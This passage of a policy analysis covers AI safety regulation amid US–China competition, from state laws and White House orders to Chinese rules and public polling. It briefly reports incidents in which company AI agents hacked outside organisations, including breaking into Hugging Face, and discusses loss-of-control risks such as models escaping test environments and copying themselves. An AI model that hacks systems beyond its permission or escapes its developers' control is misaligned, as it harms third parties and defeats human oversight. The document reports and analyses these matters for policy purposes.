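Chinese developers have made similar promises but published less detail about how they keep them. Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined American companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments on safety teams and testing models for dangers, organised by a Chinese industry alliance. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, including loss of control. As in the United States, it is hard to tell from a company's commitments how much it spends on safety, and there are no good public figures for the share of staff or computing power that these companies devote to it.

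Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. As a result, the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Moonshot gave up this performance, which some customers would have wanted, even though it was behind the American leaders and competing with dozens of Chinese companies. Theoretical models of a race predict the most corner-cutting from companies in that position.

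Moonshot did not give up much hacking ability by removing the material. The previous Kimi scored 33% on the same test, so the new model is far better at hacking even after the removal. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so it can't monitor what users do or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Removing material before training is one of the few precautions that remain in place after a model's weights are released, but users can train the model further on whatever Moonshot left out. How much the removal improves safety depends on how difficult and expensive that further training is.

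## Regulation during the competition: the record and the arguments

Only a government could set a common rule for American companies, and in December 2026 no federal law limits how they develop frontier AI. Three states have passed safety laws, only one of which is fully in force, and six companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the president. China has more binding rules, but most of them concern the content a model may generate for the public.

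### American rules

President Joe Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Days later, he ordered officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development, and in July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which promised to cut "red tape" and discouraged states from regulating AI (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

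Three states did so anyway. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) set out the main duties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 |
| Company must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
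| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's RAISE Act places its heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law explicitly covers loss of control. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

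None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each company writes its own framework, and the Illinois auditors will check whether the company follows it. In September 2026, California also passed two laws on who may audit AI companies, but it left the audits voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered experts to consider stronger measures, including placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports.

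State laws can still affect the whole industry. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), so companies have reason to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide.

### The effort to override the states

The White House objects to state regulation of AI, partly because of competition with China. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said that 50 different sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). The administration wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption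 to another bill also failed.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

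The pressure has had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. But the three frontier safety laws remain in place.

### Voluntary federal measures

Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws, and the model alarmed some federal officials. The White House drafted an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Trump refused to sign a version of the order on 21 May. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*).

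The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days for testing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. This is unusually direct evidence for the claim that competition leads to underinvestment in safety, since Trump cited China when he delayed the order and the final version allowed only a third of the original testing time.

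After the incidents of the summer, in which companies' models hacked outside organisations, the White House again chose a voluntary measure. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
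2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord also names no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard notes, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says lawmakers may eventually want to make the measures law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

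### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The AI bill they are most likely to advance is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. As introduced, it would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

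The bill would also have barred states from adding duties in these areas. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version also adds disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring the most powerful models to go through a federal testing programme before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could halt a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

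Any of these would probably need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A federal law that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely before 2029, and one he could accept would probably not slow companies much.

### Chinese rules

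China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator. Since November 2025, companies have also had to meet numerical tests, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in a report relayed by the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG. At least 96% of the sampled training material must count as safe, and before launch the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the prompts that could produce forbidden answers. Companies must also label AI-generated content.

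"Safe" here mainly means free of subversion, violence, discrimination and unauthorised images of people, so a chatbot could pass every test and still be able to escape its developer's control.

China's Cybersecurity Law, one of the country's main national statutes, has included general provisions on AI since amendments took effect in January 2026. The provisions commit the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. They do not specify what developers must do if a model resists control.

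Beijing warned in its AI safety governance framework of September 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The expanded 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Neither version sets binding limits on frontier developers.

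China is writing more specific rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In a May 2026 policy, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. It relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards and outside tests and, unlike Amodei, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

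In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly capable of escaping test environments and copying itself. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would require a licence for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or rank in the top ten on a leaderboard. Exporters already have to register such transfers. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The draft covers only exports, so a company could still build a model that escapes and run it in China.

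Both countries mention loss of control over AI in official documents, but neither yet has a national rule that would stop a company from training a model its developers could not control.

### How much time a rule costs

The simplest argument against regulation is that China will benefit from any time American developers spend complying with it. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to outrace China, not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that in military AI, moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by a lot and intended to stay ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

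The argument that regulation would erode the American lead is stronger for some rules than for others. Raschka found the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind in December, so a compulsory 90-day review of every American release could erase nearly the whole lead in released models. It would reduce the lead in capability much less, because a company can keep training its next model while the government tests the last one. A 30-day review may add no delay if it overlaps with tests the company would have run anyway.

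The state laws don't require companies to wait before deploying a model. A company must publish its report on a new model by the day it deploys the model, and it reports incidents after they happen. The cost of complying is mostly staff time and auditors' fees.

Estimates of compliance cost are a poor guide to that amount. The most prominent comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, whose chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the CCIA expects. The estimate therefore reflects predicted growth more than the cost of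 compliance. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025, not only the few that apply to frontier developers.

The fines in New York's law give a rough idea of how much it could make a company spend on safety. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the minimum revenue at which the law's main duties apply. A company that cared only about profit would not spend much more on compliance than the fines it expected to avoid. Unless violations piled up or customers cared about them, the law could not force such a company to spend ruinous amounts, and so could not force it to be very safe.

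### Whether China would gain

Another objection is that the United States can't check what China does while American companies slow down. Sacks complained that Biden's order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to AI controlled by China. The worry has some theoretical support, since Gan found that certain American pacing rules increase the risk to the world if China keeps racing.

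New York's law covers models that a company deploys in the state, wherever the company is based (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). But New York would find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American office, particularly if users had downloaded the model.

Arbel and Tokson answer that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to justify giving up ordinary regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and disclosed little about how it worked. Rivals still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often helps competitors advance too. The economist Kenneth Rogoff makes a similar argument in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations. If China can copy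 or steal each American breakthrough, he argues, a permanent race brings danger without a lasting advantage.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few weeks of testing would lose the contest for ever. It is weaker against someone who thinks even a temporary lead of a few months is valuable, for instance because it gives defenders time to repair software before an attacker has an equally capable model. The reply also depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let followers catch up. If they are wrong, the same few months could amount to a much larger gap in capability, and delay would do more harm than they allow.

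### Who benefits from the rules

Some critics think regulation helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Malone News, compares AI with meatpacking in 1906. The big Chicago packers supported federal inspection and got the government to pay for it, and the rules were extended to smaller competitors that could less easily afford to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise supported the Illinois audit law, which passed the state House 110 to 0 (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*).

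The comparison fails at the most important point, because the main duties in the frontier laws don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This exemption gives small startups a slight advantage over OpenAI. The objection is stronger against laws on the use of AI, which affect many more businesses. Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small firms and may drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

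Trump makes nearly the opposite argument. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A weak rule might protect the leading companies and a severe one might ruin them, but the same rule can't do both.

Self-interest is easier to see in the details of a bill than in a company's support for regulation. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws and sharply limit the government's power to stop a model. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accuses the company of putting its business ahead of safety and judges the draft weaker on enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. He also quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who agrees that it is weaker but says this may be because a president could use emergency powers against a company he disliked.

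Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, shares Anthropic's fear. He welcomed the June order but worried that it largely let the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to scrutinize, and that the director could use this power against companies in dispute with the government (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). Requiring a judge's approval reduces this danger but slows the response in an emergency.

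### Rules that age

AI changes faster than most laws do, so the thresholds in those laws could become outdated. The law California passed in September 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, an equally capable model would need only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and would no longer count as a frontier model.

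Lawmakers can write rules that avoid this problem. The Chinese export draft also covers any model in the top ten of a leaderboard, so its coverage changes as models improve. Under the more rigid Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the most advanced AI, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

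The same argument counts against freezing state laws, because if rules go out of date quickly, someone has to be free to replace them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, about a proposal to stop states from regulating AI development for that long.

Regulation can also come too early. TechNet, another industry group, complained that Illinois would make auditors judge AI safety before anyone had agreed on national standards for such audits. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could already do the work, and legislators postponed the requirement to 2028. Rogoff adds that governments can correct a bad rule, whereas a disaster caused by haste may be irreversible. This argument is persuasive about extreme dangers, but a country that lost a decisive lead because of a bad rule might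 not be able to regain it.

### One rule for domestic rivals

The best economic argument for regulation is that it lets each company count on the others to be equally careful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let them relax some precautions if competitors take fewer. If a law required the same precautions of both, neither would lose customers to the other by taking them. Gan's model shows the same effect for speed.

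Existing laws provide little of this benefit. California requires every large developer to publish a framework but doesn't say how strict it must be, so if one company relaxes its framework, its rivals still have a reason to follow. Audits make it harder for a company to break its promises but may also discourage it from making demanding ones. The argument therefore supports a common minimum standard, which none of the three states has adopted, more than it supports the laws they have passed. Even a common standard would not remove the pressure from China.

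### Accidents and theft

Regulation may also save the leader time if it prevents an accident that would delay work for longer than the regulation does. Suppose a rule delays a developer by one week a year, and a serious accident would halt its work for 26 weeks. The rule saves time on average if it lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by more than 1/26, or about four percentage points. If the halt would last only two weeks, like OpenAI's first pause of the summer, the rule would have to lower the chance by more than 50 percentage points.

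So far, accidents have caused only short interruptions. OpenAI lost weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the U.S. government responded to the whole run of incidents with an accord that slows nobody. A company might reasonably conclude that an accident would do it little damage. A worse accident could change that, but nobody knows how Congress or the public would react, and the company that caused it would bear only part of the harm.

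Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that lost trust would do the greater harm. They say a country gains power from AI by using it throughout its economy, and people who distrust the technology won't adopt it. In their view, outside testing and open rules would therefore help the United States compete. They cite a survey in which far more people trust AI in China than in the United States, but they attribute China's higher trust mostly to decades in which technology visibly improved daily life. This supports the view that trust matters, but it is only weak evidence that safety rules create trust.

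Security rules affect the lead more directly. New York's and Illinois's laws require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying for the research. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic found Chinese developers distilling its models in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They also think security at American companies is often inadequate against government spies. Someone who thinks a race is on should therefore want stricter security rules than someone who doesn't.

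This kind of safety slows research, as OpenAI found in the summer, but spending a month protecting a model may reduce the lead less than leaving it easy to steal.

### What China's example proves

Chinese companies narrowed the gap in 2026 while subject to regulation at home. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes strict content controls and a licensing regime. The companies' progress disproves the broadest version of the argument against regulation, that a country can't compete if it makes its companies pass tests before release.

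It proves little beyond that. China's tests mostly concern politics and public order, and teaching a chatbot to refuse questions may take much less time than showing that a model can't escape control. The tests apply before a public launch and don't cover research. China is also behind the United States, so it can make up time lost to regulation partly by learning from American models. A leader would have to make up that time without anyone to copy.

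No one knows how quickly Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules, and they might have caught up sooner. Beijing also adjusts the burden to suit the competition. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing avoids pressing the industry too hard, and the government wrote the November 2025 standard with help from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) treats the export proposal as evidence about how Beijing balances AI's risks against growth. American officials who say that regulation would let China win rarely mention that China faces the same choice and has accepted some of the burden.

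### How industry used the China argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises a forthcoming study of how technology companies have used the race with China in lobbying. The article's author wrote the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Its earliest example is from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, according to the *New Yorker*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors.

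In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

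Companies have also used the argument for opposite purposes. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The argument deserves some suspicion because each company uses it to support what it already wants.

The study also argues that American policymakers misread China. Beijing's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single national effort.

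Sacks defended the race argument, saying that DeepSeek's R1 had shown how close the contest was and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Jennifer Huddleston, who works for the Cato Institute rather than a chip or AI company, also fears that a patchwork of rules could disrupt innovation at a critical time (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). The study grants that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. A lobbyist's motive also doesn't make a claim false, and Chinese models did come much closer to American ones in 2026, as companies had predicted.

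The study is better evidence of what companies said than of what effect it had. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws also warned that China would gain an advantage, and they lost 99 to 1. Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. The article names Coefficient Giving among the groups that shaped Biden's policy on China.

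### Sorting rules by their cost in speed

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, regulation, for measures with very different effects on the pace of development:

| Effect on speed | Kind of rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act |
| Small | Outside audits, oversight by the board | Illinois SB 315, White House Accord |
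| Delays release | Tests before a model reaches the public | June 2026 order, Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Chinese chatbot rules |
| Slows research somewhat | Strict security for models and research computers | OpenAI's new standards |
| Delays research directly | Waiting periods before a company may use a new model for research | Amodei's proposed 60–90 days |
| Stops research | Emergency suspensions, bans | FRONTIER Act, Sanders and Casar's proposal |

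This ranking is a judgment, because nobody has measured these effects side by side, and it can change with the details of each measure. A short test before release is less of a burden than a badly designed audit, and an emergency power imposes no burden until an official uses it.

Competition with China is a poor reason to reject any measure in the first two rows, since the United States could adopt them all and lose days at most. It is a serious reason to oppose a long waiting period that binds only American companies, and a stronger one to oppose an open-ended halt. Lobbyists have used it against both mild and severe measures.

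The rules that burden companies least also provide the least time for safety research, but they can prepare for slower development later. A government could use incident reports to judge when a delay was needed, and auditors already inside the companies could check that every company observed it. Security takes longer to put in place, so a government that may later want to slow its companies has reason to require it first, before there is a more capable model to steal.

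## Surveys of the public and of experts

An elected government that slows its AI companies needs voters to accept the consequences. Polls can show whether Americans share their politicians' worry about falling behind China.

### How fast Americans want AI to develop

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of U.S. adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

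Other pollsters got similar answers earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". In early May, 71% of respondents to a YouGov survey (2026) said "too fast". Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

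Republicans and Democrats may be growing further apart in their views on the pace of AI. At the start of June, YouGov found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were about half of Republicans and about three quarters of Democrats. The comparison is rough because the two pollsters asked different questions. In September, President Trump denounced calls for a slowdown, which may have changed some Republicans' minds.

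Support for stopping AI, as opposed to slowing it, depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave 1,202 people four options. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll, also from September, that asked 2,064 adults to choose between pausing and continuing. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, and paired the ban with two different alternatives.

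| Poll | Measure | Main alternative | Support for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down (47%) | 30% |
| Politico | Pause | Continue | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% |

The most natural reading of these results is that many Americans would accept a halt if they could get no other protection, but prefer rules that let development continue. A campaigner could truthfully cite the last row as majority support for a ban, and an opponent could cite the first as proof that voters reject one, but both would be leaving out the alternative.

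The form of the question also matters. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Roussel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% opposed developing superintelligence before it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Opinion may have hardened between the two surveys, but some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Both organisations want stricter rules, which is another reason to check the wording of their questions before relying on the percentages.

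### When the question names a rival

Respondents can easily favour caution when a question mentions no drawback. Quinnipiac mentioned one when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a similar question that Gallup asked in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

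Other polls weighed AI safety against competition with foreign rivals. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, who chose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that contrasted safe and responsible development with staying ahead of the rest of the world. In 2024, America's New Majority Project asked voters whether they preferred limits on AI or the fastest possible development, then asked again after raising the threat of China leading in AI.

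| Poll | Cost or rival in the question | Chose safety or limits | Chose speed or leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, 2025 | Countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| The Straits Times, 2026 | The rest of the world | 73% | 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Chinese leadership, on second asking | 50% | 33% |

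Excluding the undecided, about 10% chose speed when the question mentioned only slower development, compared with 20% to 24% in the Fox and Reuters/Ipsos polls. In the 2024 survey, support for the fastest development rose by 14 points when the pollster repeated the question after a warning. Mentioning a rival therefore seems to move roughly one person in ten toward speed. This is a rough guess, because the polls differ in much more than the mention of a rival, and repeating a question right after a warning hints at the answer the pollster expects. But in all five polls, more people chose safety than speed.

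In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

These results shouldn't be read as support for a long pause, because none of the questions described what the US might lose by slowing down. Someone who accepts "slower" development may be thinking of a few weeks of testing, not a year in which China catches up. A more useful question would describe a specific tradeoff, such as a 60-day wait for every new model when the American lead is six months.

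Many respondents also don't believe the United States has a lead to give up. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. The United States is ahead in all published measurements. Knowing this might make people more willing to accept safety rules, because the country has some room to slow down, or less willing, because they would want to protect the lead.

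Most Americans think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. Pew found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the country to be the world leader, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and concludes that the public sees AI as a race the country must win. But RAND asked people how much they valued leadership, not what they would give up for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, found that most people wanted AI development to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both wishes can be met only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States can give up some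 of it.

Two organisations got opposite headlines from polls that found similar opinions on state AI laws. The industry group TechNet (2025) found that 71% preferred a single national policy on AI development to 50 state policies. It then asked how worried people were that a "fragmented system" of laws would make it harder to beat "adversaries like China". The AI Policy Institute reported that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, but another 50% chose a middle option, letting states act until Congress passes a law. Together, these groups make up 66% who would accept federal rules in the end, close to TechNet's 71%, so the disagreement is about what should happen until Congress acts.

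### Experiments on wording

Comparing polls by different firms can't isolate the effect of mentioning China. An experiment could do so by asking half the respondents a question about safety rules and the other half the same question with a clause about China added. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest survey to this topic is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. GovAI told every participant that an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. Some then read one of three short news articles, which contained either a call for the United States to stay ahead of China, a quote from Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or a quote from Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated two statements, one in favour of more investment in military AI and one in favour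 of cooperating with China even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk made much difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because the introduction had already mentioned the race to everyone. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how people respond when nobody mentions China. People didn't see the two policies as opposites, since agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05).

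Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more recent method to survey 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of invented regulations that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. The margin is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because respondents also had to weigh the other features. The proposals didn't mention falling behind a rival, so this survey doesn't measure how competition with China affects these preferences either.

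### Opinion in China

Lundgren and Tallberg's sample included 2,036 people in China and 2,012 in the United States. Both countries were among those with the highest support for regulating AI. Americans clearly preferred regulation aimed at safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

The findings on international rules are less encouraging for an agreement. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support for international over national rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to sign a deal, although the question was about regulation in general, not a deal between them.

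Chinese people are also more positive about AI than Americans. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, which Klaassen and McDonald cite, 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The polling company Ipsos found in a 2026 survey of 32 countries that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

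In a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, but 85.3% also agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, but about 61% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

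All of these figures call for caution. Elite students don't represent the Chinese public, and online panels tend to miss older and rural people. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes, or may say they support government regulation because that is the safe answer. This would most affect questions about government authority. Fear of the authorities is a less obvious explanation for agreement that China needs American cooperation. Even accurate polls would be a weaker guide to policy than in the United States, since Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections.

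### AI researchers and policy specialists

Specialists know more than voters about what safety work might achieve, but there is much less systematic evidence about their views. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters as bad as human extinction. The typical estimate for extinction itself was around 5%. These answers predate the models and accidents of 2026, and people who build AI have no proven record of forecasting its effects on society. Still, the answers strongly suggest that some people within the field are worried too.

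A researcher who thinks the risk is high may still not support slowing down if they expect rivals to go ahead anyway. The open letters for a slowdown don't show how many researchers support one, because people choose to sign them and those who disagree aren't counted.

There is even less evidence about cooperation. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. They found people on each side who worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, so these fears are not unique to the West. The statements can't show how common the fears are, because prominent people who aren't worried have less reason to make a statement, and Chinese officials may be following an agreed line in public. A survey asking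 specialists in both countries the same questions about pausing and verification would be far more informative, but none seems to exist.

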